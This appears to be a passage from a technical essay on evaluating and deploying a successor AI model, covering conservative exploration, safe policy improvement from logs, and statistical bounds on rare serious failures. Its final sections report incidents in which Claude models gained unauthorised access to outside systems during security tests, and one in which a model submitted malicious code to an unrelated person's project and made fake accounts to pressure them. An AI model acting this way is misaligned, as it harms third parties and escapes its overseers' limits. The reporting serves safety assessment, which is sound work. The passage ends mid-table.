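Reviewing the results only at fixed intervals permits even more trial. Garcelon and colleagues study a constraint that applies only at regular checkpoints. Between checkpoints, the algorithm may exceed the budget, provided that using the default from then until the next checkpoint would make up the shortfall. Suppose the company in the example reviews its service every 30,000 requests. Even at an allowance of 0.1%, the incumbent could make up 28 successes by the next review, and the trial never needs more than 18, so the company can start it on the first day. If the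 reviewer may check at any time without warning, the algorithm has to meet the limit at every step, and this advantage disappears.

### Varied requests and an uncertain incumbent

So far each model has had one success rate for all requests. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, let the best choice depend on the request. They describe each option in each situation by a list of numerical features, and assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights. The default is now a policy rather than a single fixed option. The same weights apply in every situation, so the algorithm can learn something about other situations from a trial in one.

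In this setting Kazerouni and colleagues prove that their algorithm uses the default only a limited number of times, however long the service runs. The number depends on the allowance and on how far the default falls short of the best choice. In their simulations, with 100 options and the tenth best as the default, the ordinary algorithm broke the limit in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds when α was small, and the conservative algorithm never broke it. The guarantee depends on the weighted-sum assumption, which may not hold for the quality of a language model's replies.

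The incumbent's success rate may also be uncertain, for instance because it was deployed recently. Both groups of researchers adapt their algorithms to this case without changing the order of the regret. Kazerouni and colleagues' version counts the incumbent's own requests at the lowest success rate its record makes plausible, and uses the highest plausible rate to set the minimum for trial requests. An incumbent that succeeded on 95% of 10,000 tasks might have a true rate as high as 96.2%. With an allowance of 1%, the company then has to measure each trial request against a minimum of 95.3%, instead of the 94.05% it would use if it knew the rate was exactly 95%. Under this rule, a longer record helps the candidate both by building up the budget and by lowering the minimum for each trial request.

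### When a trial changes what comes after it

The budget assumes that switching back to the incumbent restores the old level of performance at once. This is reasonable when customers' requests are unrelated, but it fails when a model works on something lasting, such as a program or a stock of goods, because the incumbent has to continue from whatever the candidate left behind.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) analyses decisions of this kind. In one test problem, a warehouse manager orders stock every month. A poor order leaves the warehouse over- or understocked, and returning to the old ordering rule may not rebuild the budget until the stock has recovered. An algorithm therefore has to be more careful about trying a new policy. The number of steps on the default policy can grow with the square root of the total number of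 steps, and the guarantee also depends on how long the system can take to recover from a bad state.

The problem becomes much easier if the work comes in separate episodes that all start from the same point. The number of episodes run on the default then grows only logarithmically. A company testing a coding model could arrange this by giving it a fresh copy of the program for each task and discarding the copy if the work is bad.

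### Limits that apply to every request

A cumulative limit lets a company use past good results to offset a run of failures. If the company in the example counts the incumbent's last 10,000 requests towards the limit, a 1% allowance lets the candidate fall 95 successes short of the incumbent. The candidate could then fail about 100 customers in a row without breaking the limit. Those 100 customers would be poorly served even though the average over all customers was acceptable.

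*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires the expected reward to stay above the minimum in every episode. Its example is a robot that must not damage itself while learning to walk, however many earlier walks succeeded. Because good earlier episodes can't offset a bad one, the paper's two algorithms mix the old policy with the new one. One of them, EpsMix, picks a policy at random for each episode. It sets the probabilities so that the expected reward still meets the minimum even if the new policy is as bad as its record allows.

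Suppose this stricter limit applies to each customer request, with an allowance of 1%. Before there are any results, the candidate gets 1% of requests. If 97% of its trial requests succeed, its share can rise to about 9% after 100 trial requests and about 27% after 500, and it can take everything after about 1,700. By then the incumbent has handled about 5,200 requests, four times as many as under the cumulative limit. The trial takes longer because each request has to meet the limit on the evidence available at the time, so later good results can't reduce the loss counted for earlier trials.

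The table compares the three ways of keeping accounts for a candidate that succeeds on 97% of its trial requests and an incumbent with a known success rate of 95%. Each entry is the approximate number of requests the incumbent has to handle before the candidate can take over.

| Loss allowance (α) | Cumulative limit, results received (Du and colleagues) | Cumulative limit, lower confidence bound | Limit on every request, lower confidence bound |
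|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 35 | 125 |
| 1% | 150 | 1,300 | 5,200 |
| 0.1% | 1,700 | 19,000 | 74,000 |
| 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough | no number is enough |

EpsMix guarantees customers the minimum level of service only on average over the random draw that decides which policy handles a request. Customers whose requests go to the candidate may get service below the minimum, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their other algorithm, StepMix, is stricter. It follows the old policy for the first steps of an episode, then switches to the new one, and it moves the switch earlier as evidence accumulates. In their experiments, both algorithms stayed on the old policy at first, never broke the limit, and eventually reached the best policy, though they took longer when the limit was tighter.

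*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) also applies the limit to every round, and to many related tasks at once. Its algorithm starts with the default action and adds a small random component, whose weight must stay below α. This suits quantities that can be changed slightly, such as a price. A company can't use a slightly different language model in the same sense, so the random allocation of requests is the closer equivalent.

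Pooling results across tasks is the more useful idea for AI models. Lin and Moothedath assume that all the tasks share a simple underlying structure. Total regret then grows with the square root of the number of tasks, rather than in proportion to the number, as it would if each task were learned separately. A company that wants to use a candidate model in twenty departments might shorten the trial in each by combining the results, if the departments' work is similar enough. The proof relies on strong assumptions about how the actions vary, which Lin and Moothedath call restrictive for the later stages of their algorithm.

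### Conditions for the budget to work

All cumulative versions add results together, so they suit losses that later gains can offset, such as lost clicks and most bad answers to questions about a delivery. Harms that cannot be offset this way need a different kind of limit.

The algorithms also need prompt feedback. Wu and colleagues assume that the result of each round is known before the next begins. If the company learns only after 30 days whether a reply solved the customer's problem, it cannot credit any trial during the first month, and the candidate's share stays at α. At 1,000 requests a day, that allows 300 trials in the first month with an allowance of 1%, or 30 with 0.1%. Checking the replies by hand would let the company credit trials sooner, provided that the checker's verdict predicts the eventual outcome well.

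Success rates must also be stable. Wu and colleagues relax this requirement for the alternatives, whose rewards may then change in any way. The loss added by the constraint then rises from the order of KL/(αμ0) to the order of KL²/(αμ0)². With an allowance of 1%, 1/(αμ0) is about 105 and its square about 11,000. Wu and colleagues do not know whether a better algorithm could avoid the increase.

Even that version requires the default's average reward to stay the same. Suppose the incumbent's success rate slips to 90% because customers start asking about a new product, but the company still credits it with 95%. The recorded budget then rises by 0.0095 with every request, although measured against the old minimum it is falling by 0.04. The company would notice only if it kept grading a sample of the incumbent's replies.

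New candidates also keep arriving, whereas the theory fixes the list of options at the start. Each new candidate needs its own trial, and all the trials draw on the same allowance. With 1,000 requests a day and an allowance of 0.1%, the company can lose about 57 successes in the two months between typical releases. Testing a candidate as good as the one in the example uses about 18 of these, so the company could test three. For a service with 50 requests a day, the limit over the same period is below three, so it would have to accept a larger allowance or find evidence that doesn't put its customers at risk.

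## Safe policy improvement: what the old model's logs can show about a new one

The budget methods test a candidate on real customers. A company that cannot do this still has the incumbent's logs, which record each request, the reply and the result. The goal of *safe policy improvement* is to use such logs to choose a new policy that, with high probability, is no worse than the one that produced them.

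The logs are useful to the extent that they contain the actions the new policy would take, which is called their *coverage*. An incumbent that has answered a million requests in much the same way has a long track record, but its logs contain almost no evidence about any other way of answering.

### The requirement and a method for meeting it

Suppose the company's system now holds whole conversations. The company sorts the moments when the system must act into 25 situations. In each one, the system can answer, ask a question, offer a refund or hand over to staff. Its choice affects the customer's satisfaction and which situation comes next. With four actions in each of 25 situations, there are 100 combinations, which researchers call state-action pairs.

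Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, start from a requirement called the percentile criterion. Among all policies π, it selects the one with the highest expected performance that satisfies

P( ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the log, π_b is the old policy, and M is the environment, meaning the probability of each reward and each next situation after every action. Nobody knows M exactly, but the log makes some versions of it more probable than others. Performance, ρ, is the average total reward a policy earns, with later rewards counting for less. The condition requires a probability of at least 1 − δ, given the log, that the new policy performs no more than ζ worse than the old one.

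Finding the best policy under this condition takes too much computation in all but tiny problems. Laroche and colleagues use a simpler procedure:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the log.
2. Where the count is below a threshold, copy the probability with which the old policy took that action.
3. In each situation, give all the remaining probability to the well-counted action with the best estimated long-run result.
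4. Re-estimate the long-run results under the changed policy, and repeat until the policy stops changing.

Suppose that in one situation the old policy answers 60% of the time, asks a question 30%, offers a refund 9% and hands over 1%, and only handovers are too rare to judge. The new policy still hands over 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, it takes whichever of the three remaining actions looks best.

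Earlier theory supplies a threshold. With S situations, A actions, a total reward of at most V and a discount factor γ (the weight of a reward relative to one a step earlier), it is

N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ)

If every state-action pair occurs at least N times in the log, then with probability 1 − δ the policy that looks best in the log is within ζ of the best possible policy, and therefore at most ζ worse than the old one.

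In the example, suppose the discount factor is 0.95, the maximum reward is 1, the permitted error is 0.1 and the confidence level is 95%. The fraction is then 320,000 and the logarithm is 25.6, so the company needs about 8.2 million observations of every pair. For 100 pairs that is 820 million decisions, even if the old policy spreads them evenly. A service that makes 10,000 decisions a day would take about 225 years to log them. An error of 0.1 is also large for a reliable service, and reducing it to 0.01 multiplies the number of decisions needed by 100.

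Much of this requirement comes from the length of the conversations. If each decision stood alone, with a discount factor of zero, the same formula would require about 20,500 observations of each pair.

### Much smaller thresholds in practice

Laroche and colleagues treat the threshold as a setting to tune, and mostly used values between 5 and 20 in their experiments. At a threshold of 20, for a problem of the size above, their theorem allows a loss of up to 128, minus any improvement estimated from the log, on a scale where the best possible score is 1. That bound is too loose to be useful, so the support for these small thresholds comes from the experiments.

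Their main test was a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, where the old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated a log, trained a new policy on it and measured the result, repeating the process 100,000 times. An algorithm that simply chose whatever looked best in the log did better than the old policy on average, but it fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from very large logs. The old policy had taken some actions so rarely that the log held only one or two examples of them, and when those examples happened to turn out well, the algorithm overestimated the value of the actions.

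The copying method avoided this. Even the average of its worst 1% of runs stayed at or above the old policy's level, except for slight dips below it when the lowest thresholds were used on logs of only ten episodes. With a threshold of 20, the method was more cautious but still came close to the optimum on large logs.

This caution helps more when the old policy is good. In randomly generated problems with 50 states, copying a poor old policy limited the method when logs were small, and less cautious algorithms did better without being unsafe. When the old policy was close to the best possible, only the copying methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. A company usually knows how well its current model performs, but not how much better a model could do, so it can't easily tell which case it is in.

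In experiments by Laroche and colleagues, a safety test rejected every new policy produced by two rival methods. Robust MDP looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across all plausible environments. RaMDP subtracts a penalty from the reward for actions that rarely appear in the logs. Both methods are meant to adopt a new policy only if it passes the test, but Laroche and colleagues reported the rejected policies' performance anyway. Robust MDP's policies did terribly because they stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and ignored the goal. RaMDP, with a well-chosen penalty, had one of the two best average scores on the grid, although some of its runs on small logs were catastrophic. A company that obeyed the test would have kept the old policy in every case, including the many in which the new one was better.

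### When the old policy never varies

Suppose the incumbent always hands over complaints about damaged goods. The log then has no examples of it answering, asking or offering a refund in that situation. Zero examples is below any threshold, so the method copies the old policy's probability of zero for all three actions. It assigns the remaining 100% to the best action with enough examples, and handing over is the only candidate. If the incumbent is equally consistent in every situation, the method returns the old policy unchanged, however long the log is.

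A longer record is useful only if the incumbent's behaviour varies. If it offers a refund in 2% of these complaints, about 1,000 complaints are enough to reach a threshold of 20 refunds, though the theoretical threshold would take 410 million complaints. If it never offers a refund, no number of complaints is enough. With a loss allowance, good results from the incumbent allow live trials of an alternative. Logs alone don't allow such trials, so a perfectly consistent incumbent can keep gaining trust indefinitely without making any alternative easier to judge.

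A softer method reduces the all-or-nothing effect of the threshold. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, give each situation an error budget ε and require that

Σ e(a) · |π(a) − π_b(a)| ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the actions and e(a) is the margin of error for action a, which shrinks with the square root of its count. Well-documented actions therefore use little of the budget, and rare ones use a lot. If the new policy also looks at least as good as the old one in every situation, by the log's estimates of the old policy's long-run results, its true loss is at most εV/(1 − γ).

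To keep that loss within 0.1 in the example, ε has to be 0.005. The company could then move about half a percentage point of probability from an action with 2,000 observations to one with 20. This tiny change would give the rare action slightly more evidence in the next round of logs. An action that never occurs has an infinite margin of error, so its probability stays at zero.

Nadjahi and colleagues found in their experiments that the softer method performed better than the original, both on average and in the worst runs. They also prove a guarantee for a wider set of policies, but its error term grows with the cube of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), while the original's grows linearly. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the horizon is 20, so the error term is multiplied by 8,000 instead of 20.

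Both methods require the probability that the old policy would take each action. If people made the decisions, or the provider doesn't disclose the model's probabilities, the company has to estimate them. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) uses the frequencies in the log and proves that this adds an error, which shrinks as the number of logged episodes grows. By its formula, the company in the example would need about 25 million conversations to bring the added error down to 0.1, at an additional 5% risk. Again, the experimental results were far better than the theory guarantees, and using the estimate reduced performance only slightly.

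A company that uses AI models can copy the old policy more simply by continuing to call the old model. It can send the new model the kinds of requests for which the evidence is good enough and send the rest to the old one. This works only until the provider retires the old model. The company then loses its safe fallback and has to choose among models that all lack the old model's record.

### Reweighting old results

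Another approach estimates a new policy's performance by giving more weight to logged cases that the new policy would have made more likely. If the old model offers refunds 10% of the time and the new one would do so 50% of the time, each logged refund counts five times. This is *importance weighting*. For a conversation with H decisions, the weight is a product of such ratios:

w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_H|s_H) / π_old(a_H|s_H)]

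Multiplying each conversation's result by its weight and averaging the products gives an estimate that is correct on average, as long as the old policy has some chance of taking any action the new one would take.

Multiplying many ratios produces extreme weights. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step, and the new one always takes one particular action. A logged conversation is then relevant only if the old policy's choice matched the new one's at every step. With 10 decisions this happens in one conversation out of 1,024, and with 30 in about one out of a billion. The few matching conversations get enormous weights and all the others get zero.

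*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) proves that the mean squared error can grow as fast as 2^H. It also shows that a common variant, which has some bias but gives more stable estimates, can need on the order of 2^H episodes to reduce its error by a constant factor.

The problem is much smaller if the two versions behave differently in only part of the task. Guo and colleagues show that when an update changes a single three-step routine, used once per episode, the calculation behaves as if the episode had three steps, whatever its real length. An update that changes only how the system processes refunds is therefore far easier to assess from logs than a new model that words every reply differently.

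A cleverer formula cannot remove the difficulty altogether. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, consider any method that has to find a nearly optimal policy from logs, when someone fixed the logging policy in advance. In the worst case, the number of episodes it needs is at least of the order of

A^min(S − 1, H)

divided by the square of the permitted error. With 25 situations, four actions and ten steps, the first part alone is about a million. Starting from an old policy that is already nearly optimal does not help. The task stays manageable if either the number of steps or the number of situations is small, and for single, unrelated decisions Xiao and colleagues note that passive logs are about as useful as active experiments. Their comparison assumes logs from a policy chosen to cover the options, which a company's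 incumbent usually is not.

### Why a language model's answers have so little coverage

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So even two similar models seldom write the same long answer. If the candidate writes a 300-token reply and the incumbent would have given each token a probability of 90%, the incumbent would produce that exact reply about once in 50 trillion attempts at the same request.

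Counting works no better, because most customers' requests are worded differently and occur only once. Applied literally, the copying method would keep the old model for almost every request.

The same problem appears in experiments with agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used one agent's logs to predict how another would perform on tasks such as online shopping and answering questions. The likelihood ratios spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Importance weighting often ranked the agents in nearly the reverse of their true order, with an average rank correlation of −0.61 (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation).

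Liu and colleagues did much better by training a simulated environment on the logs and letting the new agent act inside it, which gave an average correlation of 0.82. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because most of the agents were versions of the same model with different amounts of random behaviour mixed in, and each correlation was calculated from only five or ten of them. The method also predicts which agent is better without reliably estimating by how much, and the paper gives no overall bound on the method's error. A company would need such a bound to show that a candidate is no more than ζ worse.

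Logs are more informative when a system chooses among a few options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies importance weighting only to a deployed health coach's choice of tool and reply style at each turn. The study capped weights at 50, and at most 0.29% of them reached the cap. It makes no claim about results over a long series of turns. A company could use its logs in the same way to choose when to offer refunds, or to assess a model that outputs only a category or a grade.

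### How far the theory fits language models

The count-based theory treats two replies as unrelated actions unless their wording is identical, which makes coverage look worse than it is. Two replies that tell a customer the same thing will usually have the same result, so a log of one is some evidence about the other.

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses this similarity to evaluate a newer model with human judgements of an older one. Other AI models grade the new model's answers. The method then corrects those grades using the errors the same graders made on the older model's answers, giving more weight to older answers that are close in meaning to the new ones. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare pairs of answers, its estimates of how often people would prefer the new model's answer were off by 1 to 5 percentage points. On another benchmark the error was 7 to 10 points.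 Plain importance weighting was off by 26 to 41 points.

This is a large improvement, but the candidate in the customer-service example is only two points better than the incumbent, so errors of this size could easily hide the difference. Collecting more human labels may reduce the error only slowly. In the guarantee that Xiang and colleagues prove, part of the error falls more slowly when the answers' meanings vary in more dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving that part could take about a thousand times as many labels.

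The method also assumes that graders make similar mistakes on answers with similar meanings. Liu and colleagues point out that two texts that differ only by a negation can have similar values in the usual numerical representations of meaning. The method could then treat "You are entitled to a refund" and "You are not entitled to a refund" as good evidence about each other.

Safe policy improvement fits best when the new model is a modest revision of the old one. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) cap how much more likely any answer can be under the new policy than under the old one. They start with a cap so low that the result is the old policy, then raise it while the old policy's data indicate that the risk stays below a limit the user has chosen. If no higher cap passes, the old policy remains in use. *InvEvolve* (2026), in which a language model writes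 rules for managing stock, has a similar fallback. It guarantees an improvement over the previous champion when a qualifying rule exists, and only safety when none does.

Prinster and colleagues tested their cap on a small language model that proposed sequences of symbols, a synthetic stand-in for designing biological molecules. Without the cap, the share of invalid proposals rose above 80%. Moderate limits kept the risk under control and slightly improved the results, because the model wasted fewer attempts. But those limits allowed more than 60% of proposals to be invalid, so the experiment offers little guidance for a service that fails 5% of the time.

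A cap of this kind would hardly let a separately trained model change anything. If the candidate gives each token of its own 300-token reply a probability of 95%, and the incumbent gives the same tokens 90%, the candidate is about 11 million times as likely to write that reply. Any cap far below that ratio would suppress it. The company also needs both models' probabilities to apply the cap, and providers of hosted models often don't supply them.

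The company already has a candidate model, so it does not have to build a new policy from the logs. If it grades the candidate's answers offline, it needs the logs only for realistic requests. It still will not know how customers would react to the new answers.

Logs from a service that offers several models record users' reactions to each one, but comparing those reactions can mislead if users choose the model themselves. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and rates its summaries highly, so the rating partly reflects who chose the model. They prove that a company can estimate each model's value correctly by combining two other sources: a small experiment that assigns models at random and a replay of the models on stored requests. The result applies only to single replies, not conversations,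 and only to models included in the experiment.

Under these conditions the logs are useful but not essential. In one benchmark, which used real summaries and simulated user choices, Jin and Syrgkanis measured how far each method's recommended model fell short of the best one for each article. With 2,000 logged results and only 20 from the random experiment, the best method that used the logs had a shortfall of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 experimental results and no logs, the shortfall was 0.0121, slightly lower than either.

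## Rare serious failures and how far an old safety record covers a new version

Logs and trials mostly measure a model's average performance, from which we can learn little about failures that are very rare but very harmful. Suppose the incumbent in the customer-service example fails seriously on one request in 100,000, for example by deleting a customer's account or giving advice that injures someone. These failures lower its success rate by only a thousandth of a percentage point. If the candidate failed this way ten times as often, a trial of 3,750 requests would still have a 69% chance of containing no such failure. A loss allowance doesn't solve the problem, because good answers to other customers can't make up for an injury.

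### The rule of three

Suppose a model has a probability p of failing seriously on each task, independently of the other tasks. It gets through n tasks without a serious failure with probability

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

A company that wants 95% confidence that the rate is below p needs n to be so large that a model with rate p would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

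n ≈ ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p

This is the *rule of three*. It also works in reverse, so after n tasks without a serious failure, the highest plausible failure rate is 3/n. A single serious failure in n tasks raises that bound to about 4.7/n.

An incumbent with a million clean tasks therefore has a serious-failure rate below 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. For a candidate with 3,750 clean test tasks, the bound is 800 in a million. A better formula cut the number of tasks tenfold when the company compared average success rates, but no formula can do that here because 3/p is already almost exact. The candidate therefore also needs about a million clean tasks to match the incumbent's bound. Replaying stored requests can't reveal harm that arises only after the reply, so the candidate can match the incumbent's record on that kind of harm only in real use, which is the best argument for keeping an old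 model.

The candidate may still be safer, even though the company can't show it. The missing evidence matters more the worse a serious failure would be. Suppose the company considers a serious failure C times as bad as an ordinary one. The candidate avoids two ordinary failures per hundred requests, so switching is worthwhile as long as it adds fewer than 0.02/C serious failures per request. By the rule of three, about 150 × C requests without a serious failure are enough to show that. If C is 100, that is 15,000 requests, or 15 days for a service that handles 1,000 a day. If C is 10,000, it is 1.5 million requests, or about four years, and by then the provider will probably have retired both models.

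At 1,000 requests a day, the incumbent won't have a million clean tasks either. In fourteen months, roughly the life of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would handle about 425,000. If none of them led to a serious failure, the upper bound on its serious failure rate would be 7 in a million. A service as busy as Verint's, with 5.3 million chats a month, handles a million in six days. A candidate there could complete a million tasks within a week, but if its true rate were as high as 800 in a million, it would cause about 800 serious failures in that time.

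### What a clean record can miss

The rule of three assumes that the company notices every serious failure. If it notices only a share d of them, the bound after n tasks with no noticed failure is 3/(d·n). After a million such tasks, the bound is 6 in a million if the company notices half of all serious failures, and 30 in a million if it notices a tenth.

Serious failures can stay hidden for months even at a company that looks for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three of the cases. The fourth dated from January 2026, but Anthropic didn't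 find it until August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Tasks may also not be independent. If customers' requests come in groups of 100 so similar that the model handles either all or none of them safely, a million clean tasks count as only 10,000, and the bound rises to 300 in a million. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, analyse software whose failures may come in clusters, as a self-driving car's might when road conditions suddenly change. They find that assuming independence can make a safety claim too optimistic, though sometimes it does no harm. If assessors start with too little confidence in the software, a long run of successes can eventually make them less confident that it is reliable enough.

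A log may also lack the detail needed to judge how dangerous the failures were. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a danger. If the log records both only as failures, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. A customer-service log that records only whether each request succeeded has the same weakness.

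A safety record covers only the situations that arose while the company was collecting it. A model's answers to a million questions about deliveries provide very little evidence of what it would do with access to customers' bank details.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three uses only the count of clean tasks. An assessor usually knows more, for example that the software around the model blocks large refunds. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor expresses such knowledge as a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then updates it with the observed results. When there are no observed failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors can justify a probability for every possible rate.

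*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires much less of the assessor, who states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give after the observed results.

Suppose the company requires a serious-failure rate below 1 in 100,000, which takes 300,000 clean tasks by the rule of three. Before deployment, its assessor is 90% sure that the model meets a much stricter goal of 1 in 10 million. The calculation has to place the other 10% of belief where it is least favourable, which turns out to be just above 1 in 100,000. A much higher rate would soon produce a failure, so a clean record would rule it out quickly, while a rate only slightly too high takes longest to detect. The least favourable place for the 90% is exactly at the goal. With p for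 the required limit and ε for the goal, the assessor's confidence after n clean tasks is at least

0.9 · e^(−εn) / (0.9 · e^(−εn) + 0.1 · e^(−pn))

The assessor's confidence that the model meets the goal reaches 95% after about 75,000 clean tasks, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. If the assessor were only 10% sure at the start, reaching 95% would take about 520,000 clean tasks.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply conservative Bayesian inference to deaths caused by self-driving cars. In the United States in 2013, human drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe, the rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death, a figure made well known by an earlier RAND Corporation study. With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor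 who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million such miles, and one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. No distance is enough to show that the car is more than a hundred times safer, because the assessor has stated no belief about fatality rates lower than that.

The method depends on the stated beliefs being justified and on the assessor using the right worst case. Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. The least favourable prior for the claim that a failure rate is below some limit differs from the one for the claim that the next thousand tasks will go well. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who uses the worst case for one claim to support another errs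 on the side of optimism.

### How much of the record a successor inherits

An assessor with good reason to think a change made a system no worse can give the old safety record some weight. Anthropic (2026) uses experience with prior models as one kind of evidence in its risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has operated in one city through autumn and winter and is about to operate there in spring and summer. The assessor wants to show that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 driving scenarios. In the paper's worked example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from autumn and winter replace only about 120 of those needed in spring and summer.

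That figure depends on several assumptions. The assessor is 80% sure, for each season, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure that the car is no more likely to fail in the new season than in the old. The assessor holds the second belief because hazardous scenarios make up 14% of driving in the old season and 9% in the new. The car has not failed in either season, and the researchers treat scenarios as independent.

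Additional old evidence helps less and less. With 200 clean scenarios in the new season, confidence is 84.4% without any old evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 old scenarios. It levels off there, at a value that depends on the assessor's beliefs, not just on the length of the old record. In this example, only the season changes, while the car and its software stay the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so their exchange rate can't simply be applied to a new AI model.

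Zhao and colleagues consider a new version of a car's software. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the whole record counts towards it and it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% about 170 million, far more than the old version needed. The new version can need more miles because the assessor began 90% confident that the old one was a hundred times safer than human drivers, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse than the old.

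Their formula shows why the belief about the change matters so much. Suppose the incumbent has m clean tasks and the successor n. Let θ be the assessor's belief that the incumbent meets the goal, and φ the belief that the successor is no worse than the incumbent. The lowest confidence that the successor meets the requirement is G / (G + B), where

G = (φ + θ − 1) · e^(−ε(m + n))

B = (1 − θ) · e^(−p(m + n)) + (1 − φ) · e^(−pn)

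The first term of B covers the possibility that both versions are slightly too dangerous, and it shrinks quickly as the incumbent completes clean tasks. The second term covers the possibility that the incumbent is almost perfect and the successor is slightly too dangerous. An almost perfect incumbent would have a clean record however many tasks it did, so m doesn't appear in this term, and only the successor's own tasks can reduce it.

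The table applies this formula to the customer-service example, with a million clean tasks for the incumbent, a required rate below 1 in 100,000, a goal of 1 in 10 million, and a 90% belief that the incumbent meets the goal.

| Belief that the successor is no worse (φ) | Clean tasks the successor needs |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0 |
| 95% | 21,000 |
| 90% | 97,000 |
| 80% | 181,000 |

φ must be at least about 96% for enough of the record to carry over that the successor needs no test. If φ is below about 92%, the company would do better to assess the successor from scratch, provided it could justify the same 90% belief in the goal that it had for the incumbent.

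A longer record for the old version doesn't fix this, and can even raise the requirement. In the driving example with φ at 80%, the formula always requires at least about 160 million miles from the new version, however far the old one has driven. With φ at 99%, the new version needs no test once the old one has about 93 million clean miles, but it needs one again once the old one passes about 14 billion. A record that long is best explained by the old version being close to perfect, so the small chance the assessor initially gave to the old version being better comes to dominate the calculation. Accumulated trust then makes the successor harder to approve, though only when the record is extremely long, and only because the method always uses worst-case assumptions.

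Salako, Strigini and Zhao extended these arguments in *Conservative confidence bounds in safety, from generalised claims of improvement & statistical evidence* (2021). Salako and Zhao say that this work covers more general claims of improvement, in a wider range of situations, than the claim that a new version is probably no worse.

When part of a system stays the same, more of its safety record can carry over to a new version. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a simple safety mechanism that stops the car when the learned driving software makes an error. If that mechanism prevents most accidents, the car's overall accident rate may hardly change when the driving software does. In customer service, a fixed limit on refunds works similarly, whichever model requests them. The record doesn't carry over perfectly, because a new model may make different errors from the ones the mechanism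 has caught so far.

### Whether the older model is the safer one

A company can justify a high φ only if new models are rarely more dangerous than the ones they replace. Recent tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, give reasons to doubt that this condition holds, but also strong evidence against keeping some older models.

The tests followed an incident in July 2026. AISI had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the safeguards against cyberattacks off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated person's software project and created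 fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered the behaviour after noticing unusual data transfers leaving the research systems.

AISI's researchers then tested how common such behaviour is by putting eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, several times each (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise.

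| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
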